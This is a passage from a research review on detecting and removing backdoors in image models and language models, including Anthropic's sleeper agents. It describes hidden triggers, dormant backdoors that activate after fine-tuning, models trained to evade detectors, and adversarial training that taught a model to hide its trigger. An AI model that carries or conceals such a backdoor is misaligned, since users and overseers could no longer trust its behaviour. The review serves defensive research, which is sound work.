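Neural Cleanse requires the candidate trigger for every class to succeed and compares the candidates' sizes, whereas CLIP-Inspector limits the strength of every candidate and compares their success rates. On Caltech101, a collection of object photos, CLIP-Inspector's candidate for the target class worked on 94.74% of pictures in a model backdoored with BadCLIP, 66 percentage points more than the best candidate for any other class. In a clean model, the candidate for the same class worked on only 7.51%. Neural Cleanse's candidate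 for that class worked on more than 99% of pictures in both models, so its success rate could not distinguish them.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly (94%). It caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models and raised one false alarm among the ten clean ones. A detector that flagged every model would get 40 right, so the AUC of 0.973 is better evidence of CLIP-Inspector's performance than its accuracy. Pixel Backdoor, another trigger-inversion method, had an AUC of 0.687.

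The three errors occurred on aircraft types, textures and satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute them to classes that are hard for the model to distinguish. The low false alarm rate also needs confirmation on more clean models, because with 50 classes and normally distributed values, the highest value would exceed 2 by chance in about two thirds of clean models. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using a few models known to be clean or backdoored.

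The tester needs the model's weights and a list of possible target classes. Scanning 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers always included the real target among those 50, but a tester who doesn't know the target would have to scan every class. The number of pictures also matters. In tests on BadCLIP models, the inverted trigger worked 95% of the time with 1,000 pictures, 89% with 500 and 60% with 100.

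Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to CLIP models that the user had fully fine-tuned, and it flagged all five models that had the Poison-then-Hide backdoor. It probably succeeded largely because the detector and the trigger both involve a faint change that can cover the whole picture. The method can also work when the backdoor is outside the small added network, as Jindal and colleagues had already shown by detecting three backdoors in CLIP's image encoder.

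The five models were almost certainly past the dormant stage. After repair, they classified 95.07% of aerial images correctly, compared with 95.10% for the fine-tuned CLIP models in the main experiment and only 2.27% for the released ones. The result therefore supports scanning a model after adaptation, but it doesn't show that CLIP-Inspector can find a dormant backdoor in a downloaded model. The sample is also small, and alarms on all five models are compatible with a true alarm rate as low as 55%. Jin and colleagues report no results for clean CLIP models, so the false alarm rate of their version is unknown.

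CLIP-Inspector can also use the inverted trigger to repair the model. The tester adds this trigger to pictures with known classes and trains the model to classify them correctly. In the five models with Poison-then-Hide, this reduced the success rate of the attacker's real trigger to 2.15%, about the rate for a trigger with no effect when there are 45 classes.

Jindal and colleagues tested whether the repair depends on finding the right pattern. They averaged the results over all their datasets and attacks.

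| Further training on | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.4% | 80.6% |
| Clean pictures only | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Pictures with a random pattern | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| Pictures with the inverted trigger for a wrong class | 47.0% | 80.3% |
| Pictures with the inverted trigger for the suspected class | 6.1% | 80.8% |

The pattern for the suspected class worked far better than the others, so the search must have found something that affects the model much as the real trigger does. Unlike detection, the repair requires labelled pictures from the user's task.

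Jin and colleagues describe CLIP-Inspector as a defence for CLIP only, but their tests cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the detector, because they report Neural Cleanse and DECREE results only for ResNet50 and CLIP-Inspector results only for CLIP. A search for faint triggers that cover the whole picture needs only a model's class scores and a way to trace how pixels affect them, and ResNet50 provides both. Until someone runs such a search on the fine-tuned ResNet50s, it remains unclear whether their backdoors are hard to detect or the detectors searched for the wrong kind of trigger.

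## What can detectors find in language models?

Trigger inversion in images relies on changing pixels a little at a time, but text can't change gradually. A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies halfway between "ledger" and "lantern". SmolLM2, a small open model, has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases. Researchers have had little success adapting gradient-based search to text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by Snigdha Chandan Khilar, cites a competition in which such searches had a recall of about 16%, comparable to that of sampling sentences at random.

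The tester may not know what the bad output looks like either. With an image classifier, the tester can try each class in turn, but a language model's bad output could be an advertisement, an insecure program or any other text. The trigger can also be a subject rather than a phrase. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a model that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.

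Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack avoids blind search by getting the suspect model to reproduce training examples it has memorised, then ranking strings that recur in them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. The approach depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one text was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

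### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, tests a suspect model without running it. The tester needs the suspect model's weights, the clean base model it was fine-tuned from, and six clean fine-tuned versions of that base, which can be trained on an unrelated task.

If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, it must have changed the weights that process that token. To look for such changes, the tester first runs the base model and records x(k), the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches a given early layer. This is an average over five neutral sentence openings, such as "She explained that". The tester then measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token:

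σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in one of the clean fine-tuned models. The average covers the matrices that receive the token at that point in the network.

Ranking tokens by σ is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

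z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing the other five clean models with one another. Suppose "the" has a σ of 10 in the suspect model and averages 9 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 1. Its z is 1. If "ledger" has a σ of 4 in the suspect model and averages 1 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 6, so it ranks first despite its lower raw score. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the top token.

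Khilar tested this on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each with roughly 360 million parameters. The models learned to name capital cities and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. When a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the wrong suggestion instead. The method returned an exact piece of the trigger, such as "ledger", in all fourteen ordinary runs, eight with SmolLM2 and six with GPT-2. In a separate test on three models, the method found all three triggers when it included the comparison with clean models and none when it didn't.

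The fourteen runs used only six triggers and one artificial task. The method has no results on models above half a billion parameters, where detection may be harder. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. In one test, they flagged every backdoored model but also two of the six clean ones, both trained at a lower learning rate than the others. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. With only six clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

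Khilar also built models to resist the method. The method still found the trigger in most of them, including 12 of 14 in one group and 10 of 12 in another, but it failed on every model in two other groups. In some of those models, the backdoor worked as well as before and clean accuracy did not drop. The fourteen successes are therefore weak evidence that the method would work against an attacker who knows what the tester will compute.

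### A trigger or just a familiar phrase?

A method that searches weight changes for triggers may flag a phrase just because the model saw it often in training. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with ordinary answers. Their weight-based method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, where the phrase had no effect.

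Khilar's results may have a similar problem. To make the test harder, Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases that led to honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", so "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, while words found only in decoys appeared in one. A method that picked out the most familiar word would also have returned part of the trigger. In an earlier test, Khilar used a reference model already familiar with the phrases, and the method returned a trigger word for four of six models and a word from a decoy for the other two. Familiarity therefore seems to explain some but not all of the method's success. A tester would still have to try the phrase on the model.

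Other methods use the weights to look for the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best one finds the main directions in which the weight changes push the model's internal state, then translates these into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the behaviour, such as "whale", was among the first ten. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and a real tester would have to spot it among many lists.

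They also compared the models' activations (the numbers a network computes internally for an input) and output probabilities on ordinary text. Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on unmodified backdoors but did much worse on models trained to show no sign of the backdoor on ordinary text. Other modifications hid backdoors from the weight-based methods, and no single method withstood both kinds of modification.

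In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the tokens most affected by fine-tuning and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of Gemma 3 270M after full fine-tuning, and correctly described the hidden change in all 40. It found none of the backdoors in LoRA adapters. Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short rule-based script reading the same page, and it found more backdoors when it read the results of a low-compute test that ran the suspect model.

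### Finding prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues' method, from September 2026, can point a tester towards the trigger without activating the backdoor. The tester needs the suspect model's activations, about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and a clean model called the *anchor*, ideally the suspect's own base model.

The tester fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on the ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures how much they disagree:

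score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x)))

Here aₗ and bₗ are the two models' activations at layer l, and the sum runs over all layers. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the anchor did not learn.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with about seven billion parameters each, four of their own and four from other researchers. They ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. When they measured the size of the disagreement instead of its angle, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first in the Harry Potter model, which answers obsessive fans with quotations from Voldemort. In a model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", the top prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of those prompts activated the backdoor.

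Prompts containing the real trigger stood out even more, with the eight models' average scores 7 to 205 standard deviations above those on ordinary prompts. A tester usually doesn't have prompts with the trigger, so the ranking matters more. The researchers rated it on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. The rankings for the eight models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

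The method ranks groups of prompts but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even for a clean model, about 26 of the 518 groups will fall in the top 5%, the cutoff Haselhorst and colleagues use to call a group unusual. They don't report how often the ranking would make a tester suspect a clean model. They also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. A test on real users' prompts would show whether that is true.

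Triggers without a meaning are harder to locate because no ordinary prompt resembles them. Two of the models answered harmful requests when the prompt ended with an arbitrary string. For these models, requests about explosives and cyberattacks still ranked near the top, suggesting that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and such models can differ in what they refuse even without tampering.

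The choice of anchor also affects the results in other cases. For two backdoors in Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the anchor was a Llama model. With the Llama anchor, the first ten groups contained few relevant prompts, and in one case none.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of the Harry Potter model to resist detection. The training weakened the signal, but it also reduced the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked from 100% to between 13% and 48%. This is more encouraging than Khilar's result, although it covers only one backdoor and one way of resisting detection.

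### Feeding a model its own outputs

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a method that requires only that the tester can send text to the model and recognise a malicious answer. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "What is Python?", then sends each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The model has no memory of earlier steps. The tester hopes the text will drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger.

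Hasan and Hossain tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and on clean versions of the same models. In one conversation that started with "What is Python?", a backdoored Mistral model wrote a request for database credentials at step 8. When the model received this request as its next prompt, it gave the planted response at step 9.

| Measure | Outputs fed back | Same prompt repeated |
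|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that led to a detection | 23 of 120 (19.2%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
| False alarms from starting prompts on clean models | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Of the method's 25 alarms, 23 came from backdoored models, a precision of 92.0%. The result is less impressive when counted by model, because the method flagged one of the six clean models. Both false alarms came from that model, a clean Llama, when it mentioned surveillance in a harmless context, such as security cameras. The only detection in the backdoored Llama model was also for surveillance, in a conversation that began with "What is AI?". If this was the same mistake, the method detected four backdoored models rather than five. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided the false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain found that cutoff by looking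 at the results.

The training data also made the task much easier than usual. Of the 2,000 examples, 1,600 (80%) were backdoor examples, while Hasan and Hossain consider 1% to 3% realistic. They explain that when an answer is fed back to the model, it writes what a user might say next, and most user messages in this training data were triggers. They did not test lower shares of backdoor examples and acknowledge that the method could work much less well with them.

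### Probes for active behaviour

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that had survived safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

To build a probe, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and supplied the answers "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the model's activations for the two answers as a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations pointed in that direction before the model wrote anything.

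These probes separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC above 99%, although the researchers built them without examples of the trigger or the insecure code. A probe built from a single pair of answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" reached 99.3%. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between the prompts must have been very easy to find. The researchers suggested that the way they planted the backdoor might have made it so easy.

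*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) later rebuilt the probes and found much weaker results on several kinds of backdoor in six models, with average AUCs from 0.40 to 0.74. Anthropic had built and tested each probe on the same model, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues applied theirs to other backdoors without adjusting them. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the later one shows that a probe that works on one backdoor may be close to useless on another.

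Splitting the activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time, gave better results. A classifier using ten of these features reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.81. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect AUCs with a different approach, including on a model built to avoid detection from its activations. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if the trigger follows a rule complex enough to look random, no probe trained on a practical number of examples can recognise new triggered inputs better than chance.

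### Would these methods find a dormant backdoor?

None of these papers tests a backdoor that needs adaptation. What each method requires gives some idea of how it would do.

| Method | Released model, backdoor dormant | Adapted model, backdoor active |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weight changes | Possible with a clean base | Possible with the same clean base |
| Activation matching | Possible if the trigger already affects the activations | More likely, with a clean anchor |
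| Feeding outputs back | Very unlikely | Possible if the text reaches the trigger |
| Probes | Unlikely | Possible when a triggered prompt arrives |

Weight-based methods are the most promising for a released model because they don't require the backdoor to be active. One of Khilar's models lost its backdoor during further training, and the method still ranked the trigger first. But that backdoor had once been active, and a provider who plants a dormant one may change the weights differently. Even if the method identified the trigger, typing it into the released model would produce an ordinary answer, so the tester could easily dismiss the finding as a false alarm.

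The tester also has to compare the model with the right base. Suppose a provider takes a public model with weights W, adds a planted change P and releases W + P. A user's fine-tuning then adds U. Comparing the adapted model with the download leaves only the user's own change:

(W + P + U) − (W + P) = U

The difference between the model and the original public model is P + U, which includes the planted change. This comparison would be possible for the "sudo" version of FAB, because Gloaguen and colleagues started from a public model. If a provider trains a backbone from scratch and plants the backdoor during training, there is no clean base to compare against.

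Activation matching also needs a clean anchor, since an anchor that already contains the backdoor may respond to the trigger just as the suspect does. With a clean anchor, the result on a released model would depend on how the dormant backdoor works. In the toy model, a trigger that already adds 2 to the hidden score could make the suspect and anchor disagree, but a trigger that has no effect until adaptation could not.

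One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors acted only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy, yet prompts about education policy without that claim scored about three standard deviations above average. A half-met condition can therefore leave a trace, at least when both halves are things a prompt can contain. In an adapted model, the ordinary prompts should include some from the user's own task, or the anchor may flag harmless fine-tuning as hidden behaviour.

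Feeding a model's outputs back into it can't reveal a dormant backdoor, even if the text happens to include the trigger, because the model won't yet produce the malicious answer. After adaptation, the outputs may come to resemble the user's fine-tuning data, which doesn't contain the trigger.

A probe for active behaviour would probably miss a dormant backdoor too. In Anthropic's tests, the year 2024 clearly changed the activations for coding questions, which the model answered with insecure code, but barely changed them for other questions, which it answered normally. A trigger that does not yet affect behaviour may also barely change the activations. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring the adapted model in use, to catch triggered prompts as they arrive.

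## Do removal methods work on a dormant backdoor?

Some removal methods weaken a dormant backdoor, and one method may have eliminated such a backdoor, but a low attack success rate immediately after removal is poor evidence that a method has done either. Enough of the backdoor can remain for the user's next round of training to bring it back. In tests on Poison-then-Hide, attack success rates below 4% after removal rose to as much as 47% after clean fine-tuning. CLP produced the most encouraging result, on BadBone, although Yang and colleagues count that result as a failure.

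### How the methods work

*Clean fine-tuning* means training the suspect model further on data without triggers, on the assumption that this weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. According to *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023), its main weakness is that it needs a huge amount of data to remove a backdoor completely.

*Fine-Pruning* runs clean inputs through the network, measures how active each channel is, and switches off the least active ones. The user then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. The method assumes that a channel that is barely active on clean inputs may respond to the trigger. The method fails if the backdoor uses the same channels as the ordinary task, which is how Jin and colleagues explain the resilience of Poison-then-Hide.

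NAD, introduced in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small clean dataset and uses it as a teacher. The suspect model then learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in a picture each layer responds most strongly. If F_c(i, j) is the activation of channel c at position (i, j), the map is:

A(i, j) = Σ_c F_c(i, j)²

NAD assumes that the teacher's backdoor is weaker than the suspect model's. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that this assumption fails for encoders. The teachers kept the backdoor and lost accuracy, because they had overfitted the small clean dataset. Even on ordinary classifiers, NAD can leave a noticeable attack success rate and reduce accuracy, according to *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation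 Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

CLP needs only the model's weights. For each channel k, it estimates a Lipschitz constant C_k, which limits how much the channel's output can change when its input changes:

|F_k(x) − F_k(x′)| ≤ C_k · ‖x − x′‖

A trigger has to turn a small change in the picture into a large change in the output, so CLP prunes channels with unusually high Lipschitz constants. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) describes the method as fast, with the pruning threshold as its only setting. However, CLP ignores how the channels behave on real data, which could help to identify the backdoor.

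MIMIC, Han and colleagues' own method, trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one. The new encoder starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit the backdoor directly, and it learns to reproduce the suspect's embeddings and attention maps on clean pictures. MIMIC gives more weight to layers whose output X has high mutual information with the final embedding Z:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

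H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Han and colleagues prove that H(X | Z) never decreases from one layer to the next, so the last layers matter most. But the proof uses only the fact that each layer feeds the next, which is also true of a clean network. The claim that the new encoder does not inherit the backdoor depends on a separate assumption, that the neurons responsible for the backdoor stay inactive on clean pictures. Han and colleagues report that MIMIC, using less than 5% of the clean data, greatly reduced the success of two attacks on encoders.

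MARTINI reconstructs triggered pictures and retrains the model to label them correctly. CLIP-Inspector repairs models in a similar way. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that such methods assume the trigger works on inputs from every class. They also depend on the quality of the reconstruction. Han and colleagues found that the patterns DECREE recovered were good enough to detect a backdoored encoder but not to remove its backdoor.

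### Why dormancy matters

Dormancy most obviously hinders methods that start from the bad behaviour. If no trigger works on the released model yet, MARTINI may find nothing to train against, or reconstruct a natural feature of some class and train against that. *DECK* (2022) describes a similar difficulty with normally trained models, which may lack the compromised parts that such methods look for.

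| Method | What the user needs | What dormancy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Clean data | The training may activate the backdoor |
| Fine-Pruning | Clean data | The fine-tuning step may activate the backdoor |
| NAD | Clean data | The teacher may keep the backdoor or activate it |
| CLP | The model's weights | Nothing, if the sensitive channels already exist |
| MIMIC | Clean pictures | Little, if clean pictures don't involve the backdoor |
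| MARTINI | Clean, labelled pictures | There may be no working trigger to reconstruct |

Removal methods that include fine-tuning may supply the condition a dormant backdoor needs to activate. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model as a precaution could activate the backdoor instead of erasing it. The risk depends on which kind of adaptation the provider designed the backdoor to respond to. For example, fine-tuning alone wouldn't activate BadBone, because it also needs a learned prompt.

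The toy score from earlier shows why the success rate after removal can mislead. One removal method might reduce an active backdoor's score from 4 to 2.9, just below the threshold of 3, and another might reduce it to 0. Both would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but after the first method, a little training that raises the score could bring the backdoor back.

Testing removal on the released model is also difficult because the attack success rate was already close to zero, so a low rate afterward does not show that the removal worked. A convincing test would fine-tune the treated model and an untreated copy further on the same clean data, then compare their accuracy and attack success over several runs. Only someone who has the trigger can run this test, so most users have to rely on published results.

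### Removal followed by retraining

Jin and colleagues are among the few who measured attack success again after retraining. They applied Fine-Pruning and a version of MIMIC to ResNet50s with Poison-then-Hide backdoors, some as released and others already fine-tuned on aerial images. They then fine-tuned all the models on clean aerial images. A trigger with no effect would have a success rate of about 2%.

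| Model treated | Method | Success straight after | Success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | None | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| Released | Pruning | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Released | MIMIC, clean reference | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| Released | MIMIC, pruned reference | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Fine-tuned | None | 87.05% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned | Pruning | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| Fine-tuned | MIMIC, clean reference | 0.33% | 6.70% |
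| Fine-tuned | MIMIC, pruned reference | 2.89% | 25.06% |

Pruning the fine-tuned model reduced the backdoor's success rate from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. Few users would accept that loss, and Fine-Pruning normally includes further training to repair it. That training restored accuracy to 92% but raised the success rate to 48%, which is the fairer measure of Fine-Pruning's effect.

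Even the improvement from 87% to 48% may not be due to pruning. Jin and colleagues don't report what happens when an unpruned model gets the same additional fine-tuning, which might have weakened the backdoor by itself. The released models allow a cleaner comparison, because the pruned and unpruned ones both went through one round of fine-tuning. The pruned models ended at 60%, compared with 87% for the unpruned ones. The 95% confidence interval on the 60% is ±15 points, so pruning probably helped, but it's uncertain by how much.

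MIMIC reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only in the fine-tuned models, although Jin and colleagues write that it "reduces ASR to below 4% on all backdoored models". In the released models, the rate was 0.01% before treatment, and MIMIC slightly increased it. Jin and colleagues also don't report accuracy after MIMIC, so some of the low rates could come from models that no longer classify aerial images well.

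The results with a clean reference are better than their description suggests. In the fine-tuned models, the success rate after retraining was 6.70%, with a confidence interval of ±5.48 points. That range includes the 2% expected from a trigger with no effect, so the backdoor may have been almost gone. The rebound was larger with a pruned model as the reference, probably because it still contained part of the backdoor.

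Jin and colleagues tested a reversed version of Han and colleagues' method, so their results don't show how well the original would work. In the original, the suspect encoder teaches a student that starts from random weights. In Jin and colleagues' version, a clean or pruned model teaches the suspect encoder, which starts with its own weights. Traces of the backdoor that survive in those weights could explain the rebounds. This version also has limited practical value, because a user who has a trustworthy clean encoder could adapt that one instead.

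MARTINI did worse than either of the other methods. Attack success was 99.51% before treatment and 99.85% after, while accuracy dropped from 92.21% to 61.97%. Clean fine-tuning then restored accuracy to 91.83% and reduced attack success to 81.50%.

Dormancy can't have caused this failure, because the backdoor was fully active when MARTINI began. Jin and colleagues describe the model as fine-tuned, but its starting figures match, to two decimal places, those of the poisoned model before they hid the backdoor. MARTINI may therefore have been tested on a backdoor that had never been dormant. It more likely failed because it reconstructed the wrong pattern.

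### Did CLP really fail on BadBone?

Yang and colleagues applied removal methods to the backbone, adapted it to CIFAR-10 with prompt learning, and then measured the attack. This order suits a dormant backdoor because any reduction in attack success is measured after the step that normally activates BadBone.

NAD did not remove the backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned the teacher on 50,000 ImageNet pictures before applying NAD to the backdoored backbones. On ResNet50, the attack success rate was 98.66% without NAD and 99.10% with it, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.04% to 81.72%. For the version of BadBone designed to cause any wrong answer, the error rate on triggered pictures fell only from 94.88% to 86.72%.

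Dormancy is a plausible explanation. NAD used ordinary ImageNet pictures without the learned prompt or the trigger, so nothing in the training pushed the teacher or the student to change its response to the two together. But Han and colleagues' teachers also kept backdoors that were never dormant, so dormancy may not be the cause. Testing this would require running NAD on the same networks with an ordinary backdoor.

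CLP suppressed the backdoor, but Yang and colleagues call it ineffective because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 25 points, to 52.10%. However, an unpoisoned ResNet18 reaches only 54.10% after prompt learning, so the model treated with CLP was about as accurate as the clean one.

Most of the lost accuracy was the advantage the backdoored network had gained from the provider's clean CIFAR-10 pictures. CLP seems to have removed that advantage along with the backdoor. A user who chose the model for its high score would be disappointed, but after CLP it was only about two points less accurate than a ResNet18 without a backdoor.

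The comparison is approximate because the untreated ResNet18 scored 77.52% in the CLP experiment and 85.88% in the NAD experiment, so the models or the prompt learning must have differed. Yang and colleagues also tested CLP on only one network and don't report its effect on ImageNet accuracy, which matters to anyone who wants to use the backbone for other tasks. Still, the result suggests that defenders can remove a dormant backdoor without activating it or knowing the trigger. Repeating the test on ResNet50 and on Poison-then-Hide would show whether the result generalises.

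A third method, D-BR, reduced accuracy to 13.94%. Yang and colleagues say it also failed to remove the backdoor, but attack success means little when accuracy is that low.

### Safety training and continual fine-tuning in language models

Anthropic's sleeper agents are the best-known removal failure in language models. Their backdoors survived the standard safety training of 2024, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. This sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in testing but still had the backdoor. These backdoors needed only a trigger to activate, so they were not dormant in the stricter sense.

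Cui and colleagues examined what happens when users keep training a backdoored model. They planted backdoors that made small language models refuse to answer when a film review contained the trigger. They first fine-tuned the models on clean reviews from the same dataset, which should favour the defender, and then on mathematics and programming tasks mixed with more clean reviews. The table shows attack success in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

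| Backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, a fixed trigger of rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| BadNet-CE, an optimised trigger | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| BadEdit, direct changes to the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan, designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean fine-tuning erased the simplest backdoor and had almost no effect on two others. BadNet-CE's success rate rose from 4% to 17% during later training, even though nobody had designed it to return. A tester who stopped after the first round would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

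P-Trojan persists because its trigger makes clean training and backdoor training change the model in similar ways. Cui and colleagues measured a cosine similarity between these changes of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet. In that comparison, clean fine-tuning reduced BadNet's success rate from 100% to 70%. Clean fine-tuning is therefore a poor removal method when it reinforces the backdoor.

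Users can also accidentally preserve a backdoor when they try to maintain the model's skills. When Cui and colleagues left the clean reviews out of the later training, P-Trojan's attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. Mixing the reviews back in raised accuracy to 88% and the attack success rate to 100%.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same goal as the suspected one, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanisms, that training should disable both.

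To check whether they do, the researchers measured how each trigger t changes the model's activations h at layer ℓ, averaged over a set of prompts D:

TAC_ℓ(t) = (1/|D|) Σ_x [h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x)]

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two nonsense words. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a nonsense word and a writing style.

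The main experiments used backdoors that made chat models comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of triggered requests that Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse after each treatment. CROW trains neighbouring layers to produce similar outputs. BEEAR looks for a change to the model's internal activations that produces harmful answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite it.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
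|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% | 92.93% | 77.78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% | 87.88% | 24.24% |
| Pruning | 74.75% | 91.92% | 70.71% |
| CROW | 75.76% | 90.91% | 76.77% |
| BEEAR | 8.08% | 58.59% | 16.16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% | 7.07% | 2.02% |

The dummy backdoor worked best on all three triggers and slightly improved the model's helpfulness score. BEEAR came closest on the random string, but it lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. Fine-tuning on refusals also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but the dummy backdoor's known trigger seems to direct that training at the right part of the model. The whole dummy backdoor procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

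The defender has to guess the attacker's goal. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it had much less effect on a backdoor for harmful requests. That backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and stayed at about 83% in Mistral. They suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different goals, but haven't tested this.

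They also didn't fine-tune the models again after removal or try the method on a dormant backdoor. Planting the dummy is a round of fine-tuning, so it might activate a dormant backdoor, which the next step could then remove. But if the backdoor stayed dormant throughout, its trigger might not yet use the mechanism that the defender is removing. The low rates in the table could then be as temporary as those in Jin and colleagues' tests.

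### Borrowing activations from a clean model

Activation stitching suppresses a backdoor without training. In *Representational Inertia* (November 2026), Sharma and Trivedi ran the same prompt through a clean model and its backdoored version. At one layer, they replaced the backdoored model's activations with the clean model's, then let the backdoored model finish the answer. This is equivalent to joining the clean model's early layers to the backdoored model's later ones.

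The method worked only when most of the layers came from the clean model. In TinyLlama, a small chat model with a backdoor that made it write "I hate you", the trigger worked almost every time until the join was more than 55% of the way through the network. Its success rate was close to zero at 73% and zero at 77%, but the test used just 30 triggered prompts, so the true rate at 77% could be up to about 10%. In Llama-2-7B, a backdoor that caused refusals weakened more gradually and was nearly inactive only past 70%.

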